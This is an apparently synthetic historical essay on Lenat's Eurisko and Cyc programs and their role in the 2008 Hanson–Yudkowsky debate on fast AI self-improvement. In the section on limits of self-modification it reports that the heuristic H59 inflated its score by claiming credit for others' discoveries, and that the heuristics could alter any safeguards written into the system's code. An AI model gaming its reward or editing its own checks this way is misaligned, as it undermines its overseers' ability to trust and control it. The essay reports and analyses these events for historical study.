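# Eurisko and Cyc in the 2008 Hanson–Yudkowsky debate on fast AI self-improvement

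## Eurisko: how it worked and what it achieved, 1976–1984

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about how suddenly advanced artificial intelligence might arrive. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published their posts as a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" means a fast, local rise in one AI's ability, over weeks or hours, that puts it far ahead of everything else. Yudkowsky took the possibility seriously because of recursive self-improvement, in which a system's improvements to itself make it better at improving itself further. Hanson doubted that one project could get far ahead of the rest of the world, since most tools need thousands of small insights that accumulate across a large community. They disagreed partly about whether an AI's power comes mainly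 from its architecture, the general design by which it represents and processes information, or from its content, the knowledge it holds or can draw on. They discussed Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford University from 1976 into the early 1980s, because it was a working program that rewrote some of its own rules. It made progress for a time and then slowed to a halt. Yudkowsky offered one explanation for this, while Hanson found Lenat's own quite plausible.

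### AM, the program before Eurisko

Eurisko grew out of AM, the "Automated Mathematician", which earned Lenat his doctorate in 1976. Lenat gave AM 115 concepts from elementary set theory and 243 heuristics, which are rules of thumb that suggest, judge or rule out things to try. He then let it explore without a theorem to prove. In *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, the journalist George Johnson (1984) described two of AM's heuristics. One was to explore a concept by finding instances of it, and the other was to try a more general version if the concept had few instances.

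With rules of this kind, AM went surprisingly far. Ken Haase, an MIT researcher who partly rebuilt both AM and Eurisko, described the steps in *Discovery Systems* (1987). AM began with a test for whether two lists are equal and loosened it into a test for whether they are the same size. Another heuristic then built a function that made any two lists of the same size identical by replacing every element with the token T. A list of five T's can serve as the number five. Once AM restricted its list operations to such lists, it had addition and multiplication. It reached prime numbers through factorization, then restricted addition to primes and arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. Ritchie (1991) recalled in *Learning from AM* that the work drew a great deal of attention because the progress looked spectacular. Lenat supplied some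 of the interpretation, though, including the name "Numbers" for AM's class of lists of T's.

After roughly 200 discoveries, AM began to find fewer good concepts. It defined numbers that were both odd and even, and other concepts with one instance or none. According to Johnson, the share of good concepts among its new ones fell from 62.5% to under 10%. Lenat first thought this was because AM's heuristics suited sets but not the arithmetic it had moved into. He tested this by adding some new heuristics by hand, but the share of good concepts rose only slightly.

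Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, later gave a different explanation. AM stored the definition of each concept as a short piece of code in the programming language Lisp, and it made new concepts by altering that code. Replacing "Set" with "List" in the definition of a set of sets, for instance, produces another meaningful concept. This worked because Lisp is so close to mathematics that a small change to a short Lisp definition often yields a useful mathematical idea. As AM built on its own results, definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and blind edits to code that long rarely produce anything useful. Haase found a further cause in the step that had produced the numbers. Its output had no internal structure for the same heuristic to work on, so AM could take that step only once.

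### How Eurisko worked

Lenat's remedy in 1976 seemed simple. If AM failed because it lacked new heuristics, a program could treat heuristics as another field to explore and discover new ones the way AM had discovered prime numbers. It took six years to get this to work.

Eurisko stored its knowledge in units, each a record for one concept or heuristic, with named fields called slots. The unit for the energy gun, a weapon in a war game, had slots for the classes it belonged to, the damage it did, its creator and its date of creation. Kinds of slot had their own units, so the program could record facts about its own vocabulary. Many units had a Worth, a score from 0 to 1000. The energy gun had two, one for how useful the guns were on ships and another for how useful the unit had been to Eurisko's research. The second score fell from 500 to 400 after attempts to draw analogies between energy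 guns and other weapons failed.

Eurisko ran in three nested loops. The outermost loop picked a topic, such as number theory or games, and stayed with it for anywhere from minutes to, rarely, days of computing time. Each topic had an agenda, a ranked list of tasks such as "find some examples of prime palindromes", each with reasons attached. The middle loop took the top task, re-examined its reasons and moved it down the list if they no longer applied. The innermost loop collected the heuristics relevant to the task and ran each for about a minute. Eurisko then recorded what had succeeded and the resources used. A failed task usually went back on the agenda, along with new tasks that might help it succeed later.

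Since a heuristic was itself a unit, other heuristics could edit it, as one of Lenat's examples shows. A heuristic called H12 had succeeded many times. A second heuristic, which was to generalize any operator with such a record, added a task to an agenda. When Eurisko reached that task, a third heuristic found that the conditions in one of H12's slots were joined by AND and created a variant that used OR instead. The variant passed its preliminary relevance test far more often than H12 did but was truly relevant no more often. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several new heuristics, any of which would have ruled it out in advance. Most of these were too sweeping, so Eurisko gave each only a limited chance of being followed while it tracked their performance. One that survived was never to replace AND with OR in the condition of a heuristic.

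Early attempts at this went badly "time after time," in Lenat's words. At that stage, each heuristic consisted of two large blocks of Lisp, an IF and a THEN, some longer than a page. Editing them nearly always produced something useless or worse, for the same reason that AM's edits had stopped working. Lenat and his colleagues gradually broke the blocks up. For example, many rules ended by printing a message, so the group created a slot called ThenFinallyPrint and moved the printing instructions there in shortened form. They did the same for other categories of test and action until no general IF or THEN remained. The average code in a slot shrank from 60 lines to 3, and the old editing operations again began to produce a high proportion of good heuristics.

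Eurisko eventually took part in this too, defining on average one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found. But people had spent years on the redesign that made its self-editing productive.

### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko's best-known success came in a war game, Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. The rules filled well over a hundred pages. Fleet design decided most battles, because they involved little tactical skill. A fleet could include up to 100 different ships, each with about 50 parameters that could take about ten values apiece, so no systematic search could cover the possibilities.

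Lenat entered 146 units by hand to describe the game and supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships, fairly fast and moderately armored, each with one enormous gun. This was close to what the game's designers considered optimal after modeling it with linear programming, a standard method for finding the best mix under constraints. Eurisko then altered the fleet, fought the new version against the old in simulation, and looked for differences that might explain the result. It proposed several rules, each of which would have favored the winner, and checked them against past battles. If more than one rule survived, it designed new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, and tested them in battle. The alterations were random at first, but the rules soon began to steer them toward more ships, smaller ships and thicker armor. The energy gun's score as a weapon fell from 500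 to 100 once it was clear that a ship could carry enough armor to withstand it.

By the autumn of 1982 this work had taken about 1,300 hours on Xerox Lisp machines. Johnson put the number of simulated battles at about 10,000. That figure is not in Lenat's paper but is consistent with it, since it implies an average of about eight minutes per battle and Lenat reported that battles took two to thirty minutes.

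Lenat took a fleet of 96 ships to the national tournament in San Mateo, California, on the July 4 weekend of 1981. Most were small, slow and heavily armored, with dozens of minor weapons each. Most of the other entrants brought about twenty large ships with huge guns and little armor. In the typical battle that Lenat described, Eurisko lost 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and the enemy lost 5, which left 81 against 15. After the second exchange it was 70 against 11, and after the fourth 46 against 1. The fifth destroyed the last enemy ship, though Johnson's account stops at the fourth. Eurisko lost more ships than the enemy in nearly every exchange, but it had started with far more.

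Two stranger designs supported the main force. In one simulation, a lifeboat had been the sole survivor of a bad fleet because nothing could hit it, round after round. Eurisko made it a rule to include such a boat, then searched for a ship that could destroy one in case an opponent had the same idea. In the final, Lenat pointed out to his opponent that if Eurisko were losing, he could leave only the unhittable boat in the front line, repair the rest of the fleet behind it and restart the battle, as often as necessary. The opponent did a few calculations and surrendered. Eurisko's opponent in the second of the six rounds had also surrendered without a shot, although Johnson mentions only one such surrender.

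Lenat acknowledged that Eurisko had found loopholes in the rules, with little bearing on real naval design. Under those rules, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 crew members and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Most ships also carried a single laser whose only purpose was to absorb damage.

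About every twelve hours of machine time, usually in the morning after a night's run, Lenat went through the results, deleted heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked. He put the credit for the win at "about 60/40% Lenat/Eurisko" and added that neither could have won alone. He said that all the innovative designs came from the program, but that some flawed rules would have wasted enormous amounts of time had he not caught them. The split is his impression, and he described no run in which he had left the program to itself, so it is hard to say how far Eurisko would have got without him. It seems clear that he contributed no expertise in the game, since neither he nor anyone else on the project had played it before the tournament.

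For 1982 the organizers changed the rules and, among other things, banned the repair of damaged ships. Eurisko won again, with a fleet composed mostly of very fast ships with no armor. Many of its specific design rules were now useless, but more general ones still held, in particular the rule to choose a nearly extreme solution. That rule had led to a fleet of 96 ships in 1981, when the limit was 100, and in 1982 it quickly led to a ship with almost no defenses, which made the last opponent resign. This is probably the best evidence that Eurisko's learning accumulated. But the knowledge that carried over was about Traveller, and Lenat did not report that the program had become any quicker at learning other things. He was still looking forward to the 1983 contest when he finished his paper, but he ended up staying away. He later told Johnson that the organizers had threatened to end the tournaments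 if Eurisko entered and won again.

### Results in other fields

Eurisko's results in other fields were patchier. In mathematics it started from about 200 concepts and some fifty heuristics, into which Lenat and two colleagues had condensed most of AM's 243. In about 500 hours it considered another thousand concepts. Around 200 of these were interesting, including 11 valuable new heuristics and 7 useful new types of slot. One of the heuristics was sound advice about computing rather than mathematics: if a program will use an inverse function even once, it is usually worth searching for a fast way to compute it. Lenat wrote that, "sadly", the program devised no powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. He suspected that great minds had already left nothing to find in the field, or that he had organized the mathematical knowledge too rigidly.

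Eurisko did better at chip design. Lenat worked with James Gibbons, a Stanford professor, on three-dimensional circuits, and Eurisko ran about ten times as long on them as it had on Traveller. Roughly one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting. The best was a compact device that computes two logical functions, NAND and OR, at the same time, and it became the basic building block of the group's designs. Here too a person made an important choice, when Gibbons saw that the program was working at too low a level of physical detail and had the group switch to a higher one. Johnson also credits Eurisko with a new memory cell. Lenat's paper mentions a flip-flop, a one-bit memory, but places it in a phase of systematic search, before the group went back to using heuristics.

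Lenat judged that the valuable concepts and heuristics had come from two of the fields he tried, Traveller and chip design. Both were largely unexplored, and a computer could test ideas in them by simulation. He listed such conditions for automated discovery, but conceded that it was circular to explain Eurisko's record with criteria derived from it.

### Limits on self-modification

The results most relevant to recursive self-improvement are those in which Eurisko worked on itself. Lenat gave it units for 200 common Lisp functions and for about half of its own functions. Eurisko found that EQ, a quick test of whether two items are the same object, was a special case of EQUAL, a slower test of whether they have the same structure. It then went through its own code and swapped one for the other. Most swaps in one direction were useless and most in the other were "downright bugs", but a few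 improved the program. Eurisko succeeded only with functions already split into small slots, as the heuristics had been.

Heuristics could also exploit the scoring system. One of the first that Eurisko created, H59, soon reached a Worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat and his colleagues were excited but could not see what was so good about it. They watched it closely and found that whenever a new conjecture with high Worth appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. (In Johnson's similar account, H59 looked through existing concepts and put its name on the best ones.) This kind of cheating was hard to prevent because the heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguards written into it. Lenat's group finally set aside a small body of code that the rest of the system could not change.

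Another heuristic held that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should go. By luck it was among the first that Eurisko deleted.

Lenat had also stored the three control loops as units, originally so that Eurisko could improve them. He reported that such changes had "always resulted in bugs", which seems to me the most telling result in the paper, and he attributed the bugs to the program's inadequate knowledge of programming and of how learning works.

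Of Eurisko's results, this one bears most directly on the later debate. Eurisko made no progress on improving its control loop. A better loop would have helped with everything, including the search for further improvements, while a better heuristic helps only with the tasks it applies to.

### Lenat's diagnosis

In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and John Seely Brown (1984) asked again why either program had succeeded. Their answer centred on representation, the form in which a program holds its concepts, and led them to ask where the meaning of a discovered concept "really resides". The question is fair for the lists of T's, which became numbers when Lenat named them. In a passage from the 1983 conference version, which the web page *Doug Lenat* (2023) reprints, they noted that builders of large AI programs saw acquiring knowledge as their main bottleneck. In their experience,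 finding a suitable representation, and revising it as the program moves into new areas, was just as serious a part of the problem as building tools for people to enter knowledge.

Researchers did little to test either this explanation or the earlier one, a shortage of heuristics. In an online posting, Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure for the field because no one had run the follow-up studies that could show why it succeeded and why it failed. Haase's partial reconstruction partly filled this gap.

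Lenat came to think that programs like AM and Eurisko stall because they have too little knowledge. They use up the concepts and heuristics they start with and have nothing else to draw on. So in late 1984 he and Mary Shepherd began Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand. In a later essay on machine learning, Lenat predicted that once a large store of such knowledge existed, ordinary learning would take over and extend it at its edges. He expected the system to be able to read graded texts, answer questions, and use metaphors from its existing knowledge to get past hard points.

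Some of what Lenat had reported in 1983 supports this view. He blamed the bugs in the control code on Eurisko's limited knowledge of programming, and the program learned little about its users because it had no deep model of their psychology. His account of Traveller fits it less well, because he considered the lack of common sense an advantage there. Eurisko had few preconceptions about what a good fleet should look like, while most human designers relied on analogies with real life.

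## Cyc: knowledge entered by hand, 1984 to the present

Lenat designed Cyc to avoid running out of things to discover, as AM and Eurisko both had. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) described the plan in *CYC*, when the project was about a year old. They worked at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and expected the job to take a decade. They hoped to solve two problems with the expert systems of the day, which were programs that reasoned with rules supplied by specialists. These systems failed on cases that their builders had not foreseen. One medical program diagnosed Lenat's rusty car with measles after he told it about the reddish spots. The systems also took a great deal of human labor to build, one rule at a time.

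Their remedy for both was a very large knowledge base, a collection of statements in a formal language from which a program can draw conclusions. When people's expert knowledge fails them, they fall back on more general knowledge or on an analogy with a distant field. Cyc was meant to do the same. Suppose its knowledge base stated that medical treatment resembles warfare, with bacteria as enemy soldiers and drugs as weapons. Cyc could then detect that a military rule about using infiltrators had no medical counterpart and suggest one, replacing most of the military terms with medical ones itself. Adding knowledge would become easier as the knowledge base grew.

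Lenat compared this to priming a pump. People would enter everything at first, then help Cyc to read, and eventually leave it to read alone. Once it reached the limits of human knowledge, it would run its own experiments.

Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, explained why a program could not start by learning from text. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", the word "they" means the police, but if "advocated" replaces "feared", it means the demonstrators. A program that knows nothing about police and demonstrators cannot tell which is meant, so it already needs some of the knowledge it was supposed to get from reading. Lenat thought machine learning faced the same difficulty, because "learning occurs at the fringe of what one already knows."

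In *Re: CycLing Paper Reviews*, a 1993 reply to reviewers, Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha wrote that if Cyc had a central assumption, it had to do with "Content being the bottleneck or chokepoint to achieving AI." Work on architecture, implementation and representation, which they abbreviated to "empty AIR", could take the field only so far. They described Cyc as an engineering effort to build a resource that many programs could share, rather than an experiment to test a hypothesis. This makes it harder to say what result would have counted against the assumption.

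### How Cyc represents knowledge and reasons with it

The group began by encoding encyclopedia articles but soon decided that Cyc needed the knowledge the articles left out. Its ontologists, the staff who enter the knowledge, looked for places where a writer relies on the reader's common sense. For example, if someone leads a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet", readers know that "its" refers to the horse, but they would take it to mean the barn if "head" were changed to "roof". From such a pair, an ontologist would extract the facts that horses have heads and barns have roofs, then generalize the first to "animals have heads" before entering it.

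Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, a paper that Lenat wrote with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, give an example of the reasoning. A person sees their daughter take her first step. Is that person smiling? Six assertions connect the situation to the answer:

- People love their children.
- A daughter is one of a person's children.
- Someone who sees an event knows who is acting and what they are doing.
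- A first step is a significant accomplishment.
- Learning of a loved one's significant accomplishment makes a person happy.
- A person whom something makes happy smiles.

In logical notation the first of these is (∀x)(∀y)((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y)), where ∀ means "for every", ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". To prove that the person is smiling, the program first assumes that the person is not. It combines the first two assertions to conclude that people love their daughters, so this person loves this daughter. The person has seen her walk, knows that it is an accomplishment, and is therefore happy and smiling. This contradicts the starting assumption, so the program rejects that assumption. These steps also serve as the explanation.

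Lenat and Marcus call the result an argument rather than a proof, because nearly all of Cyc's assertions are true only by default. Parents usually love their children, for example, but some do not. Each assertion also belongs to one or more contexts, called "microtheories". Lenat's example from 1995 was that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. This holds in a context that assumes healthy people and adequate light, but not during heart surgery or in total darkness. When arguments conflict, Cyc applies further rules to choose between them. Suppose most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, most residents of Vitoria speak Basque, and Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. Cyc chooses the argument that Fred speaks Basque, because it is more specific.

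General rules save a great deal of work. To know that Bullwinkle the Moose is not Mickey Mouse, Cyc could look up the pair in a list of individuals, but Lenat and Marcus estimate that such a list would need more than 10<sup>20</sup> entries. It could instead have a rule that no moose is a mouse, but covering just the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing with such rules would take on the order of a hundred million of them. The ontologists gave Cyc the Linnaean classification of species and a single rule: assume that two groups do not overlap unless one is a specialization of the other. Lenat and Marcus credit such generalizations with keeping the whole project to a few million hours of work rather than a trillion.

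Cyc began with frames and slots much like Eurisko's units. These proved awkward for simple statements such as "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", and for statements about what one party believes another wants. By about 1990 the group had moved to its own language, CycL, which extends formal logic and can express far more. But reasoning in such an expressive language is very slow, so the group stored the same knowledge in several forms and wrote specialized reasoners for them. One of these works out chains of locations in advance, so that Cyc can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way instead of following dozens of links. Cyc had 20 such reasoners by 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. It also kept a general theorem prover as a last resort, but Lenat's team noticed that over a million queries in a row had timed out after reaching it, and they switched it off in the early 2010s with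 no loss.

Cyc treated content as the bottleneck, but the project had to replace its representation and put years of work into inference. This suggests that content is hard to separate from representation and inference in practice, though it does not refute Guha and Lenat, who said only that work on representation and inference has limits.

### Forecasts and results

Lenat often predicted when Cyc would start learning for itself. In *CYC* (1990), Lenat and Guha argued that the project might conclude within five years. *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), a critical history by Yuxi Liu, collects many other forecasts, including those of 1985 and 2001 below.

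| Year | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Staff would encode 400 encyclopedia articles by 1988 and 30,000 by 1993, after which Cyc would be ready for use. | The group changed both its approach and its language, and had entered about a million assertions by 1995. |
| 1990 | The project might conclude by 1995. | In 1995 Lenat wrote that Cyc was "moving toward the transition point" at which it could support language understanding and machine learning. |
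| 1995 | Hopes for both in the next ten years were "very high." | In 2023 people still checked every assertion by hand before it went in. |
| 2001 | With help from volunteers online, Cyc would hold 100 million assertions by 2007, as many as a typical person knows, and by 2011 would know all that humanity knows. | Cyc held about 15 million in 2015 and has since reached about 30 million. |

The 1995 forecast matters most, because by then the group had entered the million assertions it had set out to write. Lenat had expected these to form a critical mass that would let Cyc, from the mid-1990s, collect further knowledge by reading and learning. Cycorp, the company he founded in 1995 to continue the project, made some progress with language. In 2006 Panton et al. reported on a system that turned English into CycL and checked the results against Cyc's existing knowledge. Human reviewers judged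 about half of the CycL sentences correct. That might help a person entering knowledge, but a program that learned unsupervised with that accuracy would soon fill its knowledge base with errors.

In 2016 Lenat spoke of the "doneness" of Cyc and said that most of the knowledge left to add was specific to particular fields, such as finance or oncology. Cyc was not done by the standard of the original plan, because it still could not read and learn on its own.

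### Cyc in 2008

Cyc was much smaller when Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about it than it is today. It had about 1.5 million assertions in 2001, and Liu estimates that the number doubled roughly every six years, which suggests a few million in 2008. By then it had more than a thousand specialized reasoners.

The Terrorism Knowledge Base, which Cycorp ran from 2004 to 2008, is a good example of what Cyc could do. It held over 200,000 assertions about more than 2,000 terrorists, 700 groups and 6,500 attacks. A user typed a question in fairly formal English, and Cyc offered fragments of CycL that might match it. The user clicked on the ones they meant, and Cyc assembled a full query and returned an answer with its reasoning. One question was which terrorists could learn to make which biological agents, and a user could hardly look up the answer as a single stored fact. An intelligence specialist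 with a little training could add up to 100 assertions an hour.

This was a capable question-answering system in a field that people had prepared for it. When Cyc was too slow at some task, the staff asked human experts how they did it quickly and often wrote a new reasoner from the answer. Cyc did not rewrite its own reasoning methods the way Eurisko had rewritten its heuristics.

Outsiders could examine only part of Cyc. Cycorp had released OpenCyc, a free subset of the knowledge base, but it lagged the full system by two years or more. Researchers could get a larger version, ResearchCyc. Both have since closed.

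### Cost, customers and public tests

According to Liu, Cyc had about 30 million assertions by 2025 and had taken about $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work. Lenat and Marcus also give 2,000 person-years. The number of assertions is a poor guide to how much Cyc knows, because the rule about species and the founding date of a terrorist group each count as one. Lenat called the number a red herring in 1995.

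The cost of each new assertion is a better test of whether Cyc's existing knowledge made new knowledge easier to enter. Liu roughly estimates that this cost fell about sevenfold after 2015. This could mean that existing knowledge had begun to help the people who were still entering assertions by hand. But Cycorp had also turned to commercial work by then, and it is easier to formalize a bank's written rules than to work out what everyone knows about fruit. Liu adds that costs fall with experience in most industries.

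Cycorp found customers. In 2005 Lenat said about half its revenue came from US government agencies and the rest from companies, and that it was profitable and debt-free. He also said perhaps half of the funding pushed Cyc in the direction it needed to go. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) covered the launch of Lucid, a company set up to sell Cyc commercially. Its clients included the Cleveland Clinic, where a doctor could type "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" and see why the system had chosen each patient. Liu argues that the known uses were ordinary expert systems, data integration and information retrieval, much like what Oracle or IBM sold. At a 2018 meeting of expert-system pioneers, a Cycorp speaker more or less agreed, calling the company "the last surviving large expert system company."

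Cycorp published so little that it is hard to tell how much Cyc's common sense contributed to these products. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, both sympathetic to symbolic AI, complained in 2015 that no one had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc. Lenat liked to cite puzzles such as the one about the police and the demonstrators as tests of real understanding, but Liu found no results for Cyc on public benchmarks. Liu also quotes anonymous former employees who recalled that programmers, facing a deadline, hand-coded answers that Lenat believed Cyc had derived from general principles. These recollections are weak evidence, but a published test could have settled the question.

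### The case for Cyc

The best argument for Cyc is that people can check its reasoning, because it records every step of an argument and the source of each fact and rule. Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) made this a main selling point. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic for the US National Library of Medicine, Cyc looked for causal chains that could explain statistical links between mutations and diseases. One chain ran from a mutation through a protein and a series of reactions to early osteoporosis. The chain also implied that patients would have slightly raised levels of active vitamin D, a prediction that researchers could check in the records and could not have drawn from the correlation alone.

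Some evidence suggests that the general knowledge was useful too. Lenat said in 2019 that Cyc's work for the Cleveland Clinic had required 120,000 new assertions, but that 95% of the assertions it used to answer queries were already in Cyc. If so, the clinic was getting more than a custom-built expert system. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) wholeheartedly agreed with Lenat that a useful AI must have a great deal of knowledge of the world built in, but he considered how to encode and use that knowledge a further question.

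By 2023 Lenat no longer presented Cyc as sufficient by itself. He and Marcus conceded that its knowledge was often too narrow, its reasoning often too slow, and its command of language worse than ChatGPT's. Language models produced plausible text that was sometimes false, and they could not reliably explain how they had reached it. Lenat and Marcus proposed combining the two kinds of system. Cyc could check a model's statements. It could also generate training data for models, consisting of millions of truths too obvious for anyone to write down, such as that people believe cats can breathe. The models could translate English into CycL.

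When the Cyc team tried this with GPT-3, the output looked nearly right at first. The team had given it a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date, but GPT-3's version had the date, rather than the person, doing the touching. Lenat and Marcus thought that repairing such a translation might still be easier for Cyc than starting from the English alone. They did not report building the combined system, so their argument rests on how well the two systems' strengths seem to match. The combined system would also rely on language models to read, which Cyc was supposed to have learned to do itself.

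### Cycorp since Lenat's death

Lenat died on August 31, 2023, a month after the date on that paper. Others have since taken up its list of what a trustworthy AI needs. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), for example, does so but describes Cyc as proprietary and complex, and Cyc's reception outside Cycorp as lukewarm, possibly because the system is closed.

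Cycorp was still advertising Cyc in 2025. Liu wrote to ask who led the company, how large the knowledge base was, whether the company had tested Cyc on public benchmarks, and whether any hospital still used it, but got no reply. The answers remain unclear in 2026.

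## What Yudkowsky and Hanson argued in 2008

Eurisko entered the debate as an example of a program that improved itself for a while and then stopped. Hanson had already raised the similar case of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, whose team in the 1960s built tools to help it build better tools but never pulled far ahead of the rest of the world. In two posts on November 24 and 25, 2008, Yudkowsky tried to explain why some processes of this kind take off while others die out. Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint both posts in their book, with comments they left under each other's posts.

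### Yudkowsky on why Eurisko stalled

Yudkowsky borrowed the quantity k from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of neutrons from one splitting atom that go on to split another. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. When Enrico Fermi's team started the first self-sustaining pile in Chicago in 1942, k was only 1.0006, yet the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. At 0.9994 it would have leveled off. For a self-improving AI, k is how much further improvement each unit of self-improvement yields. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the analogy is loose, because a program cannot apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice. It has to find a new one each time, so k could only be an average.

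His first example was an optimizing compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code and makes them run faster. If a programmer runs it on its own source code, it speeds itself up once. A second pass finds nothing new, because the faster compiler still applies the same rules. Yudkowsky then considered a compiler that normally runs out of time before trying every possible speedup. If the first pass makes it 20% faster, it gets 20% more done in the same time, so the next pass raises the gain to 24%. The extra 4 points yield another 0.8, and with further passes the total approaches 25%. Each addition is a fifth of the one before, so k is 0.2, and the final gain is 20% divided by (1 − 0.2). If k were 0.9, the same first step would lead to a final gain of 200%. If k were 1, every round would add another 20 points without end.

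Yudkowsky then turned to Eurisko, which he thought might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built. Its heuristics could edit other heuristics, including the ones that did the editing, so he called it more recursive than people, who have little experience of rewiring their own brains, or natural selection, which does not redesign itself. Eurisko still stalled, which did not surprise him. Some of its changes were as blind as mutations, and the rest came from simple rules. He thought it lacked insight, meaning abstract knowledge that lets a mind skip most of a search. One of his examples was calculus, which made many physics problems easier at once.

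Yudkowsky saw no conflict between this and a later Foom, because Eurisko had never been anywhere near human intelligence. In "Recursive Self-Improvement", on December 1, he compared a new AI to a baby. It would stall almost immediately if it had to improve itself alone, so its programmers use their own intelligence to improve it. Eventually its improvements become large enough to set off others, and k passes 1. He later wrote that k would pass 1 by the time an AI could write its own textbooks on AI theory, and probably well before.

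### How recursive Eurisko was

Yudkowsky's only cited source on Eurisko was Johnson's article, and Lenat's 1983 paper suggests that the program was less recursive than Yudkowsky supposed. Eurisko's edits to its control loops had all failed, Lenat's group had made some of the code inaccessible to it, and Lenat regularly deleted heuristics himself. Yudkowsky mentioned these deletions, yet he still described Eurisko as a more closed cycle than anything that had ever existed. The cycle was not closed, because Lenat did some of the selecting, and k would presumably have been lower still without his help.

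Yudkowsky distinguished the algorithms that do a mind's thinking from what he called metaknowledge, which is knowledge about how to make discoveries, such as the scientific method. He expected a Foom from an AI that rewrote its own thinking algorithms. Most of Eurisko's successful edits were to rules about what to try next, which seem closer to metaknowledge. Its control loops were closer to the thinking itself, and Eurisko made no progress on them. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about an AI that is good at redesigning its own algorithms, but for the same reason Eurisko is a poor example of a system that had the right kind of recursion and lacked only insight.

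Lenat blamed the failed edits to the control loops on a lack of knowledge. This doesn't clearly support either Yudkowsky or Hanson, because Yudkowsky defined an insight as a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, so a shortage of insight is also a shortage of knowledge. The two disagreed about what kind of knowledge was missing. Yudkowsky had in mind a few very general ideas. Hanson replied under the first post that insights vary enormously in how many problems they help with, and that there are probably many narrow ones and few broad ones. If he was right, a program short of insight might need many separate pieces of knowledge, which is close to what Lenat believed.

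### What one stalled program can show

Eurisko's history shows that k was below 1 for that program, or fell below 1 once it had used up the easy improvements. Nobody measured k, so it is unknown whether it was close to 1 or far below it. To measure it, Lenat would have had to run Eurisko with different amounts of starting knowledge, or with successively better designs, and count how many further improvements each improvement led to. Fermi could calculate that his pile would reach k = 1 between the 56th and 57th layers, but there is no basis for a similar calculation for Eurisko.

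Yudkowsky therefore needed other reasons to expect a threshold, and one was an argument about growth curves. If you spend the interest on a bond, your total earnings grow in a straight line, y = mt, where t is time and m is the yearly payment. If you reinvest the interest, each payment depends on how much you have accumulated, so the total grows exponentially, dy/dt = my, where m is now the interest rate. Technology, he argued, had grown roughly exponentially while human brains stayed the same. If the researchers' own minds improved along with the technology, growth should be much faster than exponential, unless the improvements failed to lead to others, in which case it should stop. Steady progress at a pace people could follow would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns. He summed this up as "flatline or FOOM", though he did not think anyone could use such equations to predict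 an actual AI's progress.

Yudkowsky gave the compiler and Eurisko as examples of flatlining, but he had no example of a program that went "Foom", or improved itself explosively. Eurisko's stall fits his argument, but it fits equally well with the view that all self-improvement soon runs into diminishing returns. In "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans", on December 4, Hanson compared the argument to a start-up's business plan. The start-up might find that in nearly all its models demand grew either much more slowly than the interest rate or much faster, and conclude that even a small chance of fast growth made it a superb investment. Investors would rightly object that very few million-dollar companies ever earn billions. Yudkowsky answered that most AIs would not take off either, and that some companies do succeed on that scale. Hanson did not deny that explosions happen, but he argued that being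 able to model one is little evidence of whether it will occur.

### "I Heart Cyc"

The argument about Cyc began with the November 25 post, in which Yudkowsky wrote in passing that Lenat had built Eurisko "before he started wasting his life on Cyc". Hanson commented that Yudkowsky was speculating about why Eurisko had stalled while ignoring Lenat's own theory, which was Lenat's reason for building Cyc. Hanson found that theory quite plausible and thought Yudkowsky should at least explain what was wrong with it.

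On this point Yudkowsky replied only with the titles of five of his earlier posts. In the first, "Artificial Addition", engineers who do not understand arithmetic try to build a calculator by entering one sum after another, such as seven plus six equals thirteen. The moral is that a calculator needs the procedure that generates the sums, which no list of them can replace. The others were "The Nature of Logic", "Truly Part of You", "Words as Mental Paintbrush Handles" and "Detached Lever Fallacy".

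Hanson took three main points from these posts:

- AI researchers had wasted time on messy systems of logic when methods based on probability worked much better.
- It is better to be able to generate specific knowledge from general principles than to be told a lot of it.
- Words work like levers attached to hidden machinery in the brain, and do nothing in a program that lacks the machinery.

Hanson doubted that Lenat would disagree with any of this. The evidence supports him fairly well on general principles, since Cyc's single rule about species replaced a vast number of separate facts. It supports him less well on logic, because Cyc's system of default rules and competing arguments was very much the sort of thing Yudkowsky was criticizing.

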